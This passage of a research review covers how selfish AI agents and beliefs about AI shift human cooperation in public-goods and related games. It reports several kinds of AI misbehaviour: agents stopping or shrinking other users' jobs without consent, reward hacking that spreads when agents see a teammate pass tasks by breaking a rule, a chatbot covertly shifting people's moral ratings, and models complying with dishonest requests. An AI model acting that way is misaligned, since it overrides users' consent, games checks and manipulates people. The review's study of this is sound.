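The effect at the third step is also suspiciously large. If each person passes on 0.18 tokens for every token they see, as in the version with punishment, three steps should produce 0.18 × 0.18 × 0.18, or about 0.006 tokens. The reported effect is ten times that, and even the low end of its confidence interval is 0.02. Some pairs of people were linked by more than one chain, but they would need about ten chains to explain the difference.

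Suri and Watts object to the way Fowler and Christakis measure distance. Everyone in these games kept moving to new groups, so a link between the behaviour of two distant people partly reflects how one person's behaviour persists over time. An effect that spreads in the usual sense passes from person to person along lasting ties, and Suri and Watts found no sign of that two steps from their generous bots. By contrast, *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks* (Bond, 2019) reports that cooperation spread in every version of the game analysed, and went furthest where punishment was cheap and severe.

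The evidence for a single step is much stronger, since several randomized experiments agree on it. Whether a selfish machine affects people further away may depend on how often partners change. A machine that free rides in a fixed team has few outsiders to affect, while one that deals with a stream of customers could affect many people directly.

### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments last only minutes. Harrell and Traeger's participants took about 10 minutes on average in Study 1 and 13 in Study 2, and Shirado and colleagues' driving task took about 18. Some studies are longer, but they don't measure how people cooperate after dealing with a selfish machine.

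*Would you behave cooperatively if nobody was watching?*, a researcher's account of a study without machines, describes people who visited a laboratory twice. Each time they decided how much of a windfall to share with anonymous strangers and how much to donate to charity. They gave less on the second visit, apparently because they had learned on the first that nobody would thank or blame them. What people learn in one session can evidently affect their choices in the next. But they may have learned only how to behave in that laboratory, and the account does not establish whether they had formed a new habit or had thought harder about the choice.

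Conversations with a chatbot can change moral opinions for at least two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried to change some of the ratings without telling them. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Among the 47 people who returned about two weeks later, the average was 6.8. Ratings did not change significantly for acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot. High ratings tend to fall a little when people rate the same thing again, but Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this out as the explanation. They did not test whether people treated anyone differently afterwards.

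Selfish advice from an AI can also influence people for longer than cooperative advice. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) had 1,283 people play a five-round game in groups of about five. Each person received 10 tokens per round, and the group had to contribute an average of 6 each or its members faced an 80 percent risk of losing everything they had kept. In some groups, every member chatted with an AI assistant before deciding how much to contribute. Assistants that encouraged cooperation raised contributions at first, but the effect faded after a few rounds even though the chats continued. Assistants that gave people excuses to contribute less had a larger effect, and it lasted much longer.

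The rules of this game may have prolonged the effect of the selfish advice. If one of five members gives nothing, the other four must give 7.5 tokens each to reach the target, and a group that has just failed has good reason to expect to fail again. The assistants also repeated their advice in every round, so the experiment can't show how long the effect would have lasted without them.

In the longest of these studies, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some people talked to a companion chatbot every day for 21 days while others played word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in their relationships with family and friends. People who thought of the chatbot as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had affected those relationships. But a companion chatbot has no reason to take anything from its user, so these results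 may not predict well how people would be affected by an agent that free rides.

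## How the belief that others are machines or use AI lowers cooperation

People might give less before anyone has acted because they expect machines, or people who consult machines, to be less generous. This differs from giving less after meeting a free-riding bot, which is a reaction to what the bot did. Experimenters can isolate the effect of expectations by having participants choose before they see anyone else's choice.

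### When others may be using AI

Atella-Suri and Kube ran an experiment with 241 people in groups of four. All the members were human, and each group played the public goods game once and then the weakest-link game once. In the first condition, nobody could use AI and everyone knew it. In the second, participants could not use AI but were told that some of the others might. In the third, participants could use AI and were told that some of the others might have to decide without it. The main comparison is between the first two conditions, because participants in them differed only in what they knew about the others.

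| Public goods game | Nobody may use AI | Only others may use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 9.53 | 7.39 |
| Contribution expected from others | 7.79 | 7.28 |
| Lowest contribution the participant finds appropriate | 7.26 | 6.47 |
| Lowest contribution they think others find appropriate | 8.64 | 6.61 |
| Closeness to the others, from 1 to 11 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Conditional cooperators | 73% | 80% |

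Participants contributed an average of 2.14 fewer tokens when others might use AI, 22 percent less than the control group. Atella-Suri and Kube report a 29 percent drop because they divide by the lower of the two averages. They used one-sided tests for the effects they had predicted. The size of the drop is uncertain, since the reported averages and standard deviations imply a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.4 tokens less to 0.1 tokens more.

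Participants may also have resented that others had a tool they lacked. People who could use AI themselves gave only 7.06 tokens, so resentment is probably not the whole explanation, though AI advice may have directly lowered their contributions. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two chatbots for advice on the game 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving nothing 43 times and giving everything 54 times. Whether someone is right to expect AI users to be selfish could therefore depend on which chatbot those users consult.

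### Lower expectations with unchanged preferences

The share of conditional cooperators stayed stable, but these people can give less when they expect less from others, even if their preferences haven't changed. For example, someone who always gives 90 percent of what she expects others to give will give 9 tokens if she expects 10, but only 6.3 if she expects 7. When everyone in a group becomes more pessimistic, each person sees the others give little and concludes that the pessimism was justified, even if nobody used AI.

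This explains only part of the drop, because expected contributions fell by half a token. Conditional cooperators also responded less strongly to others. When others might use AI, they started from a slightly higher base but added 0.80 tokens for each extra token the others gave, compared with 0.94 when nobody could use AI. Together, the lower expectations and weaker response would reduce a typical conditional cooperator's contribution by about 0.75 tokens, roughly a third of the total drop.

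The clearest change was in what people thought others found appropriate. The regression results do not support the explanation that people gave less because they felt less pressure to contribute. Among people whose other beliefs were the same, those who thought others had higher standards gave less, and the gap between conditions grew to 2.5 tokens after accounting for beliefs. The belief measures overlap heavily, so their separate coefficients are hard to interpret. Participants also stated their beliefs after contributing and may have chosen answers that justified what they had done.

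People also felt less close to group members who might use AI, which could have made them less willing to help. But participants in the AI condition rated their closeness only to members who could use AI, while the control group rated everyone, so the two sets of ratings are not directly comparable. Most of the drop in the public goods game therefore has no established explanation.

Beliefs explain much more in the weakest-link game, where average effort fell from 12.6 to 10.4 hours with AI. After Atella-Suri and Kube accounted for beliefs, the difference shrank to 0.4 hours. They had predicted that AI would help, because a well-advised player should see that everyone gains if all choose 20 hours. But even a selfish player should work less if she expects someone else to do little, since effort above the group's minimum earns nothing. This game always came second, so some of the pessimism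 may have carried over from the public goods game.

### Less help for machines and for those who help them

Researchers use the term "machine penalty" for how much less people cooperate with a partner they believe to be a machine than with a human who behaves the same way. The term does not cover lower cooperation with people who use chatbots. The penalty could also harm people if those who refuse to help machines lose other people's goodwill.

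*Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this. In one, 2,192 people played in rings of two people and two bots. In every round, each player could give up to 10 tokens to the next player, and the experimenters doubled the amount given. Before giving, players saw how much the recipient had just given to someone else. The bots always gave the same amount as their recipient had given. About half the participants knew which players were bots, while the rest thought all four players were human.

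People who knew about the bots gave 0.54 tokens less on average, holding constant what the recipient had given. Nearly all of the drop came from giving to bots, which fell by about 0.7 tokens. When the recipient was human, people who knew about the bots gave about as much as those who didn't know. Participants worried just as much about their own reputations whether or not they knew about the bots, but they thought bots deserved help less.

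A person who was stingy towards a bot could still receive less from another human. People gave a recipient about 0.38 tokens less for each token that recipient had withheld from someone else. Someone who gave 0.7 tokens less to a bot would therefore receive about 0.27 tokens less from the player behind her, who might then look stingy too.

The other experiment tested reputations directly. Each of 1,985 participants made 16 separate decisions about whether to keep a token or give it to someone who would get twice its value. In some decisions, they knew whether the recipient had helped another player. The table shows how often participants gave the token.

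| What the recipient had done | Recipient is a person | Recipient is a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Helped a person | 68% | 43% |
| Helped a bot | 63% | 43% |
| Refused to help a person | 16% | 12% |
| Refused to help a bot | 22% | 11% |

A good reputation helped bots much less than it helped people. People also gained less from helping a bot than from helping another person. Helping a person raised the helper's own chance of receiving a token from 16 to 68 percent. Because the token doubles in value, that 52-point increase is worth 1.04 tokens on average, slightly more than the one token it costs to help. Helping a bot raised the chance by only 41 points, which is worth 0.82 tokens. A person who cared only about money and expected a human observer to respond this way would help people but not bots.

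People may withhold help from machines partly because they are unsure what others approve of. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* describes an earlier experiment with a similar gap between the rewards for helping people and for helping bots. Harrell and Traeger report that the gap could shrink when participants learned how widely others shared the norm of helping.

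### Why people hold back

Low expectations of machines only partly explain why people cooperate less with them. In a 2021 study that *Playing Against the Machine* summarises, Karpus and colleagues found that people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human, but still cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Making an AI more cooperative would not solve this problem, because people would exploit the cooperation they already expect. However, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* found that people's readiness to exploit cooperative machines differs between cultures.

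People may feel no guilt partly because nobody seems to lose anything. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed the instructions of 160 earlier studies and found that 132 did not tell participants what happened to the machine's earnings. They then ran an experiment in which people chose repeatedly between a more selfish and a less selfish division of money. The groups differed only in the partner and in who received its earnings.

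| Partner and recipient of its earnings | Less selfish choices |
|---|---|
| A person | 29.9% |
| A machine, with earnings going to an uninvolved person | 24.3% |
| A machine, with earnings going to its programmer | 23.5% |
| A machine, with no information about its earnings | 14.5% |
| A machine that keeps its earnings | 13.4% |
| A machine, with earnings going to nobody | 9.4% |

When people were not told who would receive the money, they shared about half as often with a machine as with a person, and they tended to form convenient beliefs about where the money went. Roughly three fifths of the gap disappeared when they knew that a human would receive it. Harrell and Traeger's participants also did not know what happened to the bots' tokens, so the results may overstate how much less people would cooperate with an AI agent that openly works for a colleague.

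People also react less emotionally to machines than to other people. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* reviews brain-imaging studies in which people playing against machines showed less activity in areas linked to thinking about another's intentions. Unfair offers from machines produced a weaker response in an area linked to negative emotions. This could make people less kind to a cooperative machine but less angry at a selfish one.

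People do not always expect machines to be selfish. *Human Trust of AI Agents* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which people played a guessing game against humans and language models. Each player picks a number, and perfectly rational players would all choose zero. People chose zero more often against language models than against humans. They explained that they expected the models to reason well and, to the researchers' surprise, to be willing to cooperate.

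### The cost of telling people

If people cooperate less because they know a partner is a machine, hiding that fact should raise cooperation. In 2019, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues tested this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. Bots that passed as humans won more cooperation than real humans did, but lost this advantage when people knew they were bots. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions* gives the example of a help desk whose bots might solve problems faster if callers thought they were people.

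Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found a similar drop in cooperation when ChatGPT made decisions for a real person. Their 2,905 participants played five kinds of two-player game, each without feedback. Unlike in many earlier studies, a human always received the money the machine earned. In the prisoner's dilemma, 56 percent of people cooperated when they knew their partner was deciding, compared with 49 percent when they knew ChatGPT was deciding for their partner. Trust fell from 74 to 62 percent.

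ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so its behaviour gave people no reason to be wary. When they defected, its owner earned 1 unit instead of 5. People were no more lenient with ChatGPT in bargaining. When it proposed how to divide 10 units, the minimum share they would accept averaged 4.17, slightly more than the 4.12 they demanded from a human.

Participants who did not know whether their partner or ChatGPT had made the decision behaved much as people did with a known human partner, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT often. People delegated 41 percent of decisions when they could do so in secret and 38 percent when the other player would know. People therefore have some reason to break a rule that requires disclosure.

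This result is hard to reconcile with that of Atella-Suri and Kube, whose participants gave less when they merely suspected that others were using AI. One possible reason is group size. If 41 percent of people delegate to AI, the chance that at least one of three partners does is 79 percent, compared with 41 percent for a single partner. Another is that the people who faced this uncertainty in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment could also delegate some of their own decisions, whereas Atella-Suri and Kube told people that they could not use AI but others might. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

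### Why some studies find no penalty

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies of people paired with either a human or a machine that performed equally well. People were much less generous towards machines (by about 0.65 standard deviations) in tasks such as sharing money with a passive recipient. In games where both players' choices affected the outcome, the difference was only 0.09 standard deviations and could be zero. When people had to rely on their partner, they trusted machines about as much as humans.

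Differences in sample size may therefore explain some of the disagreement. The 7-point gap that Dvorak and colleagues found in the prisoner's dilemma is about 0.14 standard deviations. An experiment that compares two separate groups would need about 800 people in each to detect such a gap reliably, but the studies in the meta-analysis averaged 164 people in total. Dvorak and colleagues had a large sample and asked the same people to choose for both kinds of partner. Both features make small differences easier to detect, though asking people about both partners may also have encouraged them to treat the two differently.

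The experiments also differ in ways that could change the penalty itself.

| Experiment | Other players | Rounds | What people could see | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atella-Suri and Kube | 3 people who might use AI | One | Nothing | 22% lower contributions |
| Dvorak and colleagues | ChatGPT acting for 1 person | One per game | Nothing | 7 points in the prisoner's dilemma |
| Harrell and Traeger, ring | 1 person and 2 bots | Several | The recipient's last gift | 0.54 of 10 tokens |
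| Mutzner and colleagues | 2 people and 1 supposed AI | Ten | The group's total | None detected |
| *Playing Against the Machine* | 1 language model | Many | The partner's choices and messages | None with chat |

Repetition alone does not remove the penalty, since it persisted in the rings. But players there never received anything back from the person or bot they had helped. In *Playing Against the Machine*, people played the same partner repeatedly and could learn that GPT-5.2 rarely defected first. When they could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the model than with a human. No group played a human without chat, so the experiment can't show whether there is a penalty when people can't chat.

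Conversation does not always remove the machine penalty, people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with humans. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) let 1,152 people exchange messages with a new partner before each of ten rounds. People cooperated about as much with language-model agents designed to be fair as with humans, but less with agents that were selfish or always cooperative. The main results were the same when the researchers did not reveal which partners were machines, so people seem to have responded more to the agents' behavior than to the label. The strongest predictor of whether people cooperated was what they believed other participants would do.

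The structure of the public goods game may also protect cooperation in mixed groups. In Harrell and Traeger's experiments, people could withhold tokens from a bot without hurting anyone else. In Mutzner and colleagues' groups, withholding a token from the AI also hurt the two other people, because each token contributed gave 0.375 tokens to every other member. Even if a contributor cared nothing about the AI's earnings, two thirds of the benefit to others went to humans.

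People have less reason to contribute as machines replace the humans in their group. If all three other members are machines and no human receives their earnings, a contribution benefits only the giver, who gets back less than they paid in. Mutzner and colleagues cite an experiment by Makovi and colleagues in which people did cooperate less when they believed all their partners were machines, and only rewards and punishment together removed the difference. This argument can't explain Atella-Suri and Kube's result, because everyone who benefited from a contribution in their groups was human. Their participants also had no chance to find out how the suspected AI users would behave, and a few rounds together might have reassured them or confirmed their suspicions.

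## How selfish language-model agents are, and how they affect each other

Some people give less because they expect AI agents, or people who consult AI, to be selfish. Whether they are right depends on the model and the game. In early tests, models trained to reason usually gave much less than models that answered immediately. Newer models tend to keep their money in a one-off game, but many reciprocate cooperation when the game is repeated.

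### The first comparisons

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested whether reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, cooperate less than other models. In their public goods game, each of four players has 100 points and either contributes all of them or keeps them all. The pot is doubled and split equally, so each contribution gives every player 50 points and leaves the contributor 50 points worse off. Each model played a single round 100 times.

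| Models compared | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and its reasoning version | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99 | 93 |

In all four pairs, the model that reasoned gave less, but the difference was small for Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely gave anything to begin with. Li and Shirado also prompted GPT-4o to reason in a set number of steps, and with 15 steps it contributed 33 percent of the time. The instructions never told the model what to aim for, but in one trial it wrote a list of steps that ended with a reminder to "ensure self-interest".

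The perfect score for Gemini 2.0 Flash may reflect a preference for the first option rather than generosity. Contributing was always "Option A", and Option A was also the punishing choice in two other games. Across the four games with two options, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A in 396 of 400 trials. But it gave away nearly half of its points in a game where it had to name an amount. GPT-4o showed no such preference for Option A, choosing it only 13 times in 100 in one of the punishment games.

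Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds, in every possible mix. After each round, they told the models how many others had contributed. In groups with two of each, 57.5 percent of members contributed at first, and the rate later settled below half. Over time, GPT-4o's contributions fell more than o1's rose.

The o1 players earned more than the GPT-4o players in their own group. If only the two GPT-4o players contribute, they end the round with 100 points each, while the o1 players end with 200. Each member of a fully cooperative group also earns 200, so o1 fell behind the members of all-GPT-4o groups once its groupmates contributed less. Groups with more o1 players earned less, from an average of 3,932 points for all-GPT-4o groups to 740 for all-o1 groups. These figures are consistent with the group's total profit over ten rounds, which would be 4,000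 points if everyone always contributed.

The figures show that a few less cooperative models can lead others to give less. But newer models have replaced all of these models, so the figures can't establish how selfish a current agent would be.

### Groups that could choose sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models a way to defend cooperation. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents running on the same model chose between two groups, only one of which let members pay to reward or punish each other. Each agent then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pot, which grew by 60 percent. The paper compared the models with people who had played a similar game in a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach.

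| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | Not reported | Moved to the group with sanctions |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | Increasingly cooperative |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | No change |
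| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | No change |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | Unstable |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | Unstable |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | Increasingly defecting |

The models without explicit reasoning all became or stayed cooperative. Agents using o1-mini left the group with sanctions and eventually stopped contributing. o3-mini kept giving about the same amount whatever happened at its low and medium settings, but at its high setting it alternated between cooperation and defection, as did o1-preview.

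The average contribution of o3-mini rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens as its reasoning setting increased, so these results don't show that more reasoning always means less giving. The high setting and o1-preview had only one run each, while the other models had five. How companies trained the models may explain more of the differences in giving than the amount of reasoning does.

The cooperative models also used fewer punishments relative to rewards than people did. People used 1.66 punishments for every reward. No model used more than 0.88, and GPT-4o never punished.

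### What newer models do

Tests from 2026 only partly match the earlier pattern. *CoopEval*, a benchmark from that year, reports that recent models consistently defected in one-off social dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Reasoning may matter less than it did, because models that answer immediately have become selfish in these games too. Atella-Suri and Kube also usually got selfish advice from ChatGPT, but Gemini's advice was more evenly split, so the result doesn't hold for every model and prompt.

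Results differ in repeated games. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games. Ten of the games were about cooperation, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. Models usually played ten rounds and knew the number in advance. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent. Affonso cites human averages of about 37 percent cooperation in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and contributions of 38 percent of the endowment in public goods games.

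| Model | Cooperation overall | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | Below 2.7% |

GPT-5 Nano behaved much like the free-riding bots of earlier experiments, because it defected almost regardless of what others did. Gemini 3 Pro behaved more like a far-sighted selfish person. It cooperated while the other player could still retaliate, then always defected in the last round. A team could work with such an agent for months and not learn how selfish it is until the project ends. Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to classify, because it often cooperated in the last round, when it had nothing to gain by doing so, but almost never cooperated with a player who had just defected.

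The overall rates aren't fully comparable because the models faced different opponents. The frontier models played only against programs with fixed strategies, once in each condition, while the cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, also played against one another. A model that returns cooperation will look selfish if it mostly meets defectors. That can't explain GPT-5 Nano's score, though, because it also defected against players who had just cooperated.

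*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) supports the finding that many recent models cooperate conditionally. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91 percent of the time with generous partners and 18 percent with partners that tried to exploit them. A partner's reputation also mattered, but less. The models cooperated 62 percent of the time when it was good and 42 percent when it was bad.

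Purely selfish agents therefore exist, but many recent models don't behave that way in repeated play. A conditional agent could still harm a group of people. It would keep giving in a generous group, but if people start out stingy or their contributions begin to fall, it will cut its own and speed up the decline.

Cooperation can also change greatly from one version of a company's models to the next. In Affonso's tests, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent over a similar period. An owner who upgrades an agent might therefore turn a cooperative group member into a free rider without changing its instructions.

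### What changes the result

Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all of Li and Shirado's trials but cooperated only 8.3 percent of the time in Affonso's. Llama 3.3 70B gave nearly everything in the experiment with sanctions, but in Affonso's games it cooperated after only 14 percent of the other player's cooperative moves and 22 percent of the defections. Since the models were the same, much of the difference must have come from the experiments, which varied in the number of rounds, the other players, the wording and the available sanctions. Affonso also shuffled the order and labels of the options, so a model that favours the first option gains no advantage.

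Knowing when the game will end can greatly change how a model plays. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models play the four-player game with 20 tokens and a return of 0.4. The models gave more when the game had no fixed end than when they knew its length, but they gave no less in the last round, even when told it was the last. Teo concludes that the models recognise a general type of game and retrieve a suitable way of playing it, without working through the rounds. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden defection in round ten suggests that larger and newer models take account of the remaining rounds.

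Models that recognise the game are a problem for researchers, because their training data probably includes published studies describing both the selfish answer and the benefits of cooperating over many rounds. Li and Shirado therefore did not tell the models in advance that their game would repeat. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) describes prompts that never name the game or mention prisoners, though a model may still recognise the game from its payoffs.

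The same prompts told the model to maximise its own payoff. If an agent defects under that instruction, this shows only that it can follow the instruction. Researchers may also assign agents a character. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) does this in a four-player game, where some groups contain one agent with a different character from the other three. Such a test can show how a selfish agent affects a group, but not how often agents are selfish without being told to be.

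Models also react to details that should make no difference to a player who cares only about payoffs. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1 or 10. This doesn't change the best choice, but it changed how much the models cooperated. Cooperation also differed between English and Vietnamese prompts, sometimes by as much as it differed between models. In the paper's three-player public goods game, models knew there would be ten rounds and moved towards defection near the end.

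The length of an agent's memory can also affect how much it cooperates. In one of the games in *The Memory Curse* (2026), the model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time when it had access to one past round but only 25 percent when it had access to 80. Gemma-3-12B almost always cooperated, regardless of memory length. An agent that works with the same people for a long time may therefore behave differently from one in a ten-round test.

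Training also affects behaviour. Teo found that models trained to follow instructions contributed more at the start than versions without that training. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did, but comparisons of finished models can't show which part of the training was responsible.

Some results hold when the wording changes. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the payoffs and rewrote the instructions as a story, Llama 3.3 70B mostly stayed cooperative and o1-mini mostly stayed selfish. A reasonable forecast of how a particular agent will behave would still require testing that version, with its real instructions, in a situation close to the one where it will work.

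### Agents that act for owners

An agent's behaviour also depends on what its owner wants, and people don't always want selfish agents. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), 460 people played in groups of four. Each player started with 40 coins, and the group had ten rounds to collect 80. If it failed, players had a 50 percent chance of losing what they had kept. A player who pays a fair share of 20 in a successful group keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player also gets 20 on average, so a group has no financial reason to prefer success to the gamble.

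Some people chose their own contributions in every round. Others programmed a simple agent before the game and couldn't correct it during play. The agent's rules responded to the other players' average contribution and the total collected so far. The groups then played a second game they hadn't expected, and the people using agents could reprogram them.

When players could give only 0, 2 or 4 coins per round, groups of agents collected more than groups of people, averaging 92 coins in the first game and 80 in the second. But they reached the target no more often, because some groups collected far more than they needed while others fell just short. When players could also give 1 or 3 coins, agents collected about as much as people but succeeded less often. In that version, 91 percent of the groups of people reached the target in both games.

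These agents failed largely because their rules were imprecise and nobody could adjust them in time. The result might differ if an agent's owner were selfish. Affonso cites a study in which language-model agents complied with 79 to 98 percent of requests to be dishonest, compared with 42 percent for human agents. This suggests that an AI agent would be more likely than a human assistant to take advantage of a colleague when the boss asks.

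Paliskara and colleagues tested language-model agents that served different owners. They built 77 scenarios around four shared resources: a computing budget, a queue for adding code to a project, a clinic calendar, and group orders or bookings. The main comparison was between one agent serving everyone and separate agents for each user that could message each other. The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best possible result. For the clinic, it shows how often both an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who gave up their slot got a new one.

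| Shared resource | Claude Opus 5: one agent for all | Claude Opus 5: one agent each | Claude Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Claude Sonnet 5: one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent serving everyone honoured it about twice as often as a team of agents did.

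Much of the damage had causes other than selfishness. In the computing scenarios, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of 16. That is two to three active agents in a team of four, but fewer than two in a team of 16. An agent that does nothing leaves its own user's jobs unfinished, so this isn't free riding. The agents seem to have had no one responsible for deciding which jobs came first.

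Some agents acted at others' expense. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Yet runs with this interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. The affected users might still object, and people in a real team might trust each other's agents less afterwards.

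Messages often arrived too late in the group orders and bookings. Other agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent that completed the order, but that agent had the request in view at checkout only 47 to 67 percent of the time. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73 percent of them, compared with 46 percent in reruns without the rule.

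Other problems needed different solutions. In the computing scenarios with four or eight users, teams did better than a single agent serving everyone when they had a leader with no jobs of its own that was told to rank the work by value. In the clinic, clearer booking instructions raised the teams' success from 71 to 95 percent for Opus 5 and from 65 to 92 percent for Sonnet 5. The instructions probably would not have helped so much if selfishness had been the main cause of the failures.

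### When agents see each other's work

Rule-breaking can spread among AI agents even when they share a goal. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming tasks that they could pass only by breaking a rule. Several models that rarely broke the rule when working alone usually broke it after seeing a teammate do so, especially when the team's records showed that the teammate's work had been accepted. Rejecting the work reduced copying but didn't stop it, and warnings from honest agents also helped. Models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule every time.

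Agents here can copy a teammate's violation for two reasons. Its acceptance suggests that the team tolerates violations, and the teammate's work shows how to commit one. In a public goods game, nobody needs to learn how to keep their money, so only the first reason would apply. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) also tried to spread good behaviour, by placing cooperative agents among language models.

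### Why models are poor stand-ins for people

GPT-4o's decline alongside o1 may not show what people would do alongside a selfish agent, because people and GPT-4o may respond by very different amounts to what others give. In Fischbacher and Gächter's Zurich experiment, the average person gave 0.425 tokens more for each token that others added. Claude Opus 4.6's chance of cooperating was 88 percentage points higher after the other player had cooperated than after a defection. For GPT-5 Nano, the difference was about one point. The games differ, so these numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, a simulation with Opus 4.6 could greatly exaggerate the harm from one free rider, while a simulation with GPT-5 Nano would show almost none.

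Models also change differently from people over time. Teo compared the Qwen models with people who had played the same ten-round game. People's contributions fell, as they usually do, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size. A group of such models would not show the decline that a free rider is supposed to speed up.

A group of copies of one model also lacks the variety of a human group. The Zurich students included both conditional cooperators and free riders, and they brought different expectations to the game. Seven copies of GPT-4o start with the same training and instructions. Running the experiment hundreds of times makes the estimate for GPT-4o more precise but doesn't add variety.

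The points in these games are also worth nothing to a model. It can't be disappointed by a small payment or resent someone who took advantage of it, and it has no reputation to protect after the experiment. The games don't test how people's beliefs about machines affect their behavior, either. A person might forgive a selfish program because it has no intentions, or stop giving because somebody else's company profits from it.

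Experiments with people avoid these problems, but none has yet included a selfish language-model agent in a lasting human group. Wang, Song and colleagues paired people with selfish language-model agents, but the partners changed after every round, so there was no lasting group in which a selfish agent could start a decline in cooperation.

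## Peer punishment and reward when the free rider is a machine

In most of the games described so far, a person who resents a free rider can respond only by contributing less. This also hurts the generous members, who then have a reason to cut back too. Peer punishment lets people pay to reduce a particular member's payoff. It can keep contributions high among people because free riders dislike losing money and can change what they do. An AI agent may not dislike losing money, and it may not be able to change what it does.

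### How punishment keeps people contributing

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) tested peer punishment on 112 students. In groups of four with the usual endowment and return, the students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, some starting with punishment and others ending with it. In the punishment rounds, they saw what each member had contributed and could then give each of the others up to ten penalty points. Each point took away a tenth of the recipient's earnings for the round. Giving someone one point cost the punisher 1 token, three points cost 4 and ten points cost 30.

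Some students kept the same group for all ten rounds, while others joined a randomly chosen new group every round.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group every round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the stable groups, 82.5 percent of people gave all 20 tokens in the last round with punishment, while 53 percent of the same people gave nothing in the last round without it. Contributions rose as soon as punishment became possible, before anyone had been penalized, and dropped as soon as it ended. People who gave further below the others' average received larger penalties. In the stable groups, those who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than that average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which took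 away about two thirds of their earnings for that round.

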